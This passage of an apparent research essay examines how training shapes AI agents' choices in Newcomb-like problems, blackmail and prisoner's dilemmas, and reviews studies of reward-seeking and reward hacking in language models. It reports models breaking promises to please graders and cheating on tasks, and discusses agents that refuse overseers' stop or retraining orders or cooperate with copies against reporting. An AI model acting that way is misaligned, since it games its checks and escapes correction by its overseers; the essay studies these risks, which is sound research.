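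Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, applied this approach to a small language model, gemma-2-2b-it. Two copies that each updated after every 20-round episode ended in mutual defection. The researchers then had one copy, the shaper, update only after five episodes, based on its total reward across them. They also put a running count of past outcomes in its prompt. The shaper learned to steer its opponent into exploitable play in the prisoner's dilemma and two other competitive games. In two cooperative games, shaping improved the results for both players.

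The set-up can instead make the response fall within a single episode. Weis and colleagues needed no separate way to assign credit across episodes, because their agents adapted to each other in context. Each agent played half its games against other learners and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, without knowing which it faced. The agents learned to cooperate under both A2C, a standard policy-gradient method, and a new method the researchers designed. When the researchers told the agents whom they were playing, or removed the fixed strategies from training, both methods led to defection. The agents no longer needed to work out their opponent's strategy during play, so they had no in-context adaptation for each other to influence.

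### Responses to actions and responses to policies

In all these games, the environment responds to actions the learner has taken. The past self in Krueger and colleagues' game plays a recorded move, and a naive learner updates on games it has played. A predictor that reads or simulates the policy can respond to choices the agent never makes, which changes what assigning credit across episodes can achieve.

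Suppose a policy-gradient method in opaque Newcomb keeps the policy fixed for a series of W episodes and credits each choice with all the reward that follows in the series, without discounting. If the predictor fills the box according to the action the agent drew k episodes earlier, one-boxing leads to a full box k episodes later. If the predictor reads the policy's probabilities, it fills the later box equally often whichever action the agent drew. The later reward then cancels on average, just as earlier rewards cancel against a fresh-sample driver. The table gives the average slope per episode for a lag k shorter than W.

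| What training scores | Predictor uses an earlier action | Predictor reads an earlier policy |
|---|---|---|
| One episode at a time | −5 | −5 |
| Sampled actions, with credit over W episodes | 5 − 10k/W | −5 |
| Whole policies, each run for W episodes | 5 − 10k/W | 5 − 10k/W |

The experiments with learning-aware agents support the first entry in the middle row, but none of them tests the second. An agent that learned through such training to build up a good record might still two-box if a predictor read its weights. Population-based training belongs in the last row insofar as it copies whole policies that have scored well over long intervals, so an agent trained this way could in principle learn to one-box against either predictor. Krueger and colleagues' results give this some support, but only for an environment that responds to past actions.

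An agent can learn to one-box despite the lag if the predictor's queries are recorded and used in training. Suppose the predictor asks an old copy of the agent what it would do and fills the box if the copy one-boxes, and training credits the copy's answer as if the current policy had given it. When the policy changes slowly, the old and new probabilities of one-boxing are nearly equal, so the query adds about +10 to the slope and the real choice adds −5. The agent learns to one-box even though its current policy had no influence on the box in front of it. The full boxes that result from this change arrive k episodes later.

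## What follows for trained AI agents that are predicted or blackmailed

A blackmailer that knows its victim well is also a predictor. It gains from a threat only if the victim gives in, so it has reason to threaten agents it expects to give in and to leave the others alone.

Suppose that giving in to a threat costs an agent 10, and that refusing costs it 100 because the blackmailer then does what it threatened. The blackmailer is a fresh-sample predictor and makes its threat with probability q, its estimate that the agent will give in. With p as the probability of giving in,

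J(p,q) = q(−10p − 100(1 − p)) = q(90p − 100).

The own-action effect is +90q because a threatened agent saves 90 by giving in. Training that credits only the agent's reply to the threat therefore teaches it to give in, and it then loses 10 in every episode.

An agent that firmly refuses blackmail at the start of training is slow to learn to give in because it seldom receives a threat. If the probability of giving in, p, is a logistic function of one parameter and the blackmailer reads the current policy, an agent that starts at p = 0.01 takes about 70 times as many average policy-gradient updates to reach 0.5 as one that starts at 0.1. Most of this protection disappears if developers write the threat into the prompt, because every episode then contains a threat.

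The prediction effect is 90p − 100, which is always negative. With q = p, the expected return is J(p,p) = 90p² − 100p. Always refusing returns 0 and always giving in returns −10, so refusing is the ex ante optimal policy. An agent that gives in with probability 5/9 does worst, losing about 28 per episode, because it is threatened often and refuses nearly half of the threats.

Even training with the full slope can therefore teach an agent to give in. The slope is 180p − 100, which is negative below p = 5/9 and positive above it, so a learner that starts at p = 0.5 learns to refuse, while one that starts at 0.7 learns to give in. Recording the blackmailer's queries supplies the prediction effect but doesn't move the 5/9 threshold. Once the agent always gives in, an evolution strategy would find no improvement until it tried a version that gave in less than 1/9 of the time.

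A same-sample blackmailer threatens only when it foresees that the agent will give in. J is therefore −10p and the total slope is −10 everywhere, so this blackmailer creates no such trap.

In XOR blackmail, where payment does not remove the termites, the causal verdict is different.

| | Ordinary blackmail | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal choice | give in | refuse |
| Evidential choice | give in | pay |
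| Updateless choice | refuse | refuse |
| Total slope toward giving in | 180p − 100 | −990 |

Learners that average payoffs and learners that follow the total slope reach opposite policies in XOR blackmail, but in ordinary blackmail both end up giving in if they start above 5/9. Together, the two problems distinguish all three kinds of choice, because each problem separates two kinds that lead to the same policy in the other.

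### What present training settles

Developers train language-model agents mostly on scored attempts at separate tasks. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a loop that runs many instances of one model, carries those whose actions earned reward into the next round, and drops the rest. The task often runs in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment where an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task. Developers often use coding tasks because unit tests give a clear score. Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed until the developer releases a new version.

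This determines two of the three features of training. Training credits each attempt only for its own result, so it ignores any benefit that a prediction brings to another attempt. If a fresh-sample blackmailer appeared in training, the model would learn to give in. A sandbox could teach this by accident. If another program withheld a file until the agent handed over a password, a scorer that checked only for completion would reward the agent for handing over the password. Fixed weights rule out further gradient updates while the agent is in use, but the agent may still adapt in context.

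Few if any of these tasks seem to contain a predictor, so the third feature, which version of the policy the predictor reads, mostly doesn't apply. Without a predictor, causal, evidential and updateless agents make the same choices, so a model could complete any number of coding tasks without its rewards favouring one way of choosing over another. How the model then treats a predictor depends on how it generalizes from its training.

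*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* distinguishes two influences on how a trained model thinks. Training selects a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets it selected. Among patterns that do equally well, the outcome depends on which ones the model was more likely to have initially. For a language model, those starting probabilities come largely from human-written text, which includes long arguments about Newcomb's problem.

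*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests part of this account on small language models. The experiments assigned a fixed yes-or-no trait to each pair of prompt and answer, then varied how common the trait was and how strongly it correlated with the quality that earned reward. Traits became more common when they correlated positively with reward and rarer when they correlated negatively. The Price equation, which biologists use to relate the change in a trait to its covariance with reproductive success, matched these changes very well. But a trait that none of the answers displayed could not change.

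If nobody threatens the model in training, its rate of refusing blackmail on the training tasks is undefined, so selection can't act on that trait directly. Training can still change the trait indirectly, because the same weights produce the model's answers to prompts it has never seen. A habit that earned reward in training, such as working out which action earns the most reward in the current attempt, could carry over to threats.

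### How far trained habits spread

In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its own payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect. They then gave it three tests from outside the game: the Dictator Game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say; a measure of how much weight a person gives to other people's payoffs; and a questionnaire on narcissism. The trained model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than the original.

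This is evidence that a habit can spread from a game to other social choices. It is weaker evidence about cases involving predictors, since what changed seems to be how much weight the model gives to other players' payoffs. A purely selfish agent can still refuse blackmail, and by the calculation above it should benefit from being known to refuse.

Whether training produces reward-seekers is more relevant, because the argument that policy gradients teach agents to refuse to pay the driver and to defect against copies was about such agents. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A model that wants to please its grader behaves like one that wants to do what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards what the developers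 intend, so the researchers created cases where the two conflict.

Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set of documents, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other set, these preferences are swapped. The documents describe what each party likes but not how AI models respond, so that the copies have no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise, and compared how often each copy broke it.

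They applied this to checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when they said it rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Both sets of documents lowered the earlier checkpoint's rate well below its starting level, probably because they mention honesty so often. The gap between the two figures is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

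The same pattern appeared with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models followed the grader's preference more as training went on, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little. In a separate test, training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tasks raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

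A reward-seeker has no fixed response to blackmail. It might give in if it thought the threat was part of a task scored on completion, and refuse if it believed that graders penalize models for yielding to threats. Højmark and colleagues point out that when no grader is present, the approval such a model was seeking is undefined. So even if we knew that an agent was a reward-seeker, we would need to know what it believed about its graders to predict what it would do.

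It is also unclear how general the effect is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, but did not replicate the effect. Studies of cheating have also had mixed results. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that one group trained Olmo 3 and gpt-oss models on programming contests and got consistent cheating, but found broader misbehaviour only in some models and some runs.

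The variety of training tasks may explain part of the difference. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model in which a habit that works in only one environment competes with reasoning about reward, which works in all of them. In the model, more diverse training makes reasoning about reward more likely to win, even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a formal way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It also predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across environments. If that is right, a habit of refusing threats learned in a few environments would face more competition from the general habit of reasoning about reward as training became more varied.

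### What language models choose in Newcomb-like problems

Researchers can also ask models what they would do. The standard test is DTBench, a 2024 set of 537 multiple-choice questions written mostly by Caspar Oesterheld. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, 407 of the questions have an objectively correct answer, such as what a given theory recommends. Random guessing gets 40% of these right. The other 130 ask for the model's own attitude, such as whether one should one-box, and a model can score well on the first 407 whatever its answers to these.

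More capable models tend to favor evidential decision theory on the attitude questions. Oesterheld and colleagues first reported this trend, and Anthropic found it again when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. But one-boxing is evidence only against causal choice and doesn't distinguish evidential from updateless choice, so part of this trend could be toward updateless choice.

Two further observations suggest that it is. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports that seven leading models of early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, all one-boxed in Newcomb's problem and chose to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Functional decision theory recommends this combination. A simple evidential chooser would one-box but not smoke, though one who accepts the tickle defence would do both. When researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to name the correct decision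 theory, each picked functional decision theory 100 times out of 100.

Training can shift these attitudes. The researchers who asked that question also trained Kimi K2.6 to defect against its copies. The 32 training prompts were stories about racing drivers, fishing boats and market stalls, and never included words like "prisoner" or "Newcomb". After training, 24 of the model's 130 answers on DTBench moved from agreeing only with evidential theory to agreeing only with causal theory, and 2 moved the other way. Seven of the 24 were about predictors, which the training had not included.

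This is the most direct evidence so far that training a model on something else can change how it treats predictors. But the researchers designed the environments to produce the effect with few resources, and they expect the pressure in ordinary multi-agent training to be weaker and noisier. The DTBench answers are also opinions, and a model that endorses refusing blackmail in a questionnaire might still give in when refusing would mean failing a task.

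Choices in games are a little closer to actual behavior. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected when told the similarity was 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%.

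The other models behaved less predictably. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every similarity level, often reasoning that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose roughly at random at all levels.

The models' written reasoning supports the view that they cooperated for evidential reasons. Many treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and used it to calculate an expected payoff. They rarely expressed concern for the total welfare of both players. Kundu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a formal condition. In a symmetric game, a strategy s is stable at similarity b if no player would gain by switching to another strategy when each other player makes the same switch with probability b and otherwise stays with s. At b = 0, this is a Nash equilibrium. At b =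 1, s must be the strategy that is best when everyone plays it, which is also the one an evidential agent chooses against exact copies.

An opponent could presumably exploit this responsiveness easily, by quoting a high similarity score and then defecting. It hardly mattered which test the score came from, or whether it came from a test at all, and the Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that were random noise. Gemini, Grok and a Qwen model also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

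### Who could predict a language model

The most obvious predictor is another copy of the same model. This is a fresh-sample predictor, since each copy usually draws its own random numbers. It comes close to a same-sample predictor only if both copies receive identical input and always pick their most probable next word. Kundu and colleagues note that an exact copy needs the same base model, weight rounding, surrounding software and instructions. A blackmailer who runs a copy will rarely know the target's instructions, so the blackmailer's estimate q will be somewhat off.

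Whether an evidential agent cooperates with its copy depends on what it believes about its own probability of cooperating. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma between two copies, it cooperates only if its choice shifts the probability that the copy cooperates by more than ½. An agent that knows its exact probability of cooperating learns nothing about its copy from its choice, so it defects. An agent that considers every probability equally likely expects its copy to cooperate with probability ⅔ if it cooperates itself and ⅓ if it defects. That shift is too small, so it also defects. An agent that is sure it either always cooperates or always defects, but doesn't know which, cooperates. An evidential model that had read its own evaluation results might therefore stop cooperating with its copies.

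Anyone who holds a model's weights can predict it more accurately than someone with a rough copy. This includes the developer, anyone who steals the weights, and, for open-weight models, anyone who downloads them. They can read off the model's probabilities for a given input, or run it thousands of times and count how often it makes each choice, so they can make q as close to p as they like. This is a fresh-sample prediction, and it stays current until the model's owner trains it further.

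A blackmailer with the weights can also test many wordings of a threat privately and send only one that works. Suppose a model refuses 99% of all wordings and always gives in to the remaining 1%. Someone who tries 300 random wordings has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The relevant p is then the highest one the blackmailer can find, so a developer who measures an average refusal rate of 99% could badly overestimate how well the model resists blackmail.

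People and systems that learned from earlier versions are lagged predictors. They include users with long experience of a model, firms that keep transcripts, and other models trained on its output. The lag is harmless to them until the developer changes the weights. They then work from an old q until they catch up, so a new version that refuses threats would still receive them at first.

A model trained on another model's output may be able to predict that model's behavior better than the transcripts alone would allow. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which a teacher model's preferences passed to a student through data that contained no meaningful trace of them, but only when both had started from the same initial weights. A successor or sibling model might therefore share a tendency to give in to blackmail that has never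 appeared in any transcript, and could predict it from its own response. A rival company's model would have to rely on the transcripts.

| Predictor | Resembles | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the model | fresh-sample, current | doesn't know the target's instructions and context |
| Holder of the weights | fresh-sample, current | later training by the owner |
| System that learned from an earlier version | lagged | age of its data, different initial weights |

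Only the developer is in a position to record a predictor's queries, by playing the predictor itself during training.

### Whether developers should want updateless agents

The argument for updateless agents is strongest for models whose weights are public. Their developers can't hide how likely the models are to give in, so they can only deter blackmailers who predict the response by making that probability low for every threat. An agent that decides afresh after each threat will give in, and blackmailers can find that out in advance. Updatelessness also helps in the hitchhiker problem, so a company that wants its agents to make deals with strangers has some reason to make them updateless.

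But refusing is best only if enough blackmailers respond to predictions. Suppose a share r of them make their threat no matter what, because they are careless or can't predict the agent, and the rest behave as before. An agent that always refuses then loses 100r on average, while one that always gives in loses 10, so refusing is better only if r is below 10%.

An updateless agent applies the estimate of r that it started with, along with its original view of how later evidence should change that estimate. Its owner may never have seen or approved the estimate. If training gave the agent a poor estimate, it may keep accepting losses of 100 that its owner would gladly have paid 10 to avoid. Demski's agent, which keeps making sacrifices for a world of lizards, is an extreme case of this problem.

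The more serious objection is that an agent that had learned to refuse threats in general could become hard for its overseers to correct. Suppose they tell it to stop what it is doing or they will retrain it, and that by the agent's own standards stopping is a loss of 10 and retraining a loss of 100. These are the payoffs of the blackmail problem. If the overseers give such orders only when they expect the agent to obey, the ex ante optimal policy is to refuse, although causal and evidential choosers would stop. To avoid this, training would also have to teach the agent to treat its overseers differently, or to share their goals so that stopping was no loss to it.

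Agents that cooperate with their copies raise a similar worry, since developers may want one copy to report on another. This was one reason for the "dumb decision theory" in *Open Problems with Myopia*. The researchers who trained Kimi think some ways of seizing power might be harder for misaligned agents that choose causally. But they also think agents that choose causally are more likely to fight each other over territory and may overlook ways of avoiding the very worst outcomes.

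Developers may also lack a precise target to train for. jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, argues that functional decision theory can't be made precise. Under that theory, the agent considers what would follow if its own program returned a different answer than it does. But this supposition is contradictory in any mathematical theory strong enough to prove what the program returns, and jessicata thinks no well-defined alternative exists. The objection is weaker against updateless choice when a predictor reads the policy, because J(p,p) is an ordinary function that developers can compute or measure. It matters more when the other party is a differently written program that reasons in a similar way, because there is then no formula for how q depends on p.

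Developers could instead train agents to refuse blackmail without changing the rest of their decision-making. *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) studies this kind of problem in an economic model, where a principal can train an agent in only some situations and the agent's preferences shift in response. The best training usually over-corrects by prescribing more extreme behaviour in the trained situations than the principal wants there, to shift the agent's preferences further everywhere else. For blackmail, this would mean training agents to refuse even some demands that they ought to accept. If the agent sees the overseer's order to stop as one of those demands, over-correction makes the problem above worse.

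The advantage of such training depends on knowing which preferences the agent might form. When any pattern of preferences is possible, Gao and Wolitzky find that the principal gains nothing from trying to exploit generalization and should train on the situations that matter most. With a more pessimistic objective, the principal can do best by correcting only partially or not training at all. The mixed results on how far trained habits spread suggest that developers cannot yet predict what preferences their models will form. If so, they would do better to train directly on the threats they most expect, and on orders from overseers that resemble those threats, than to count on a general disposition turning out as intended.
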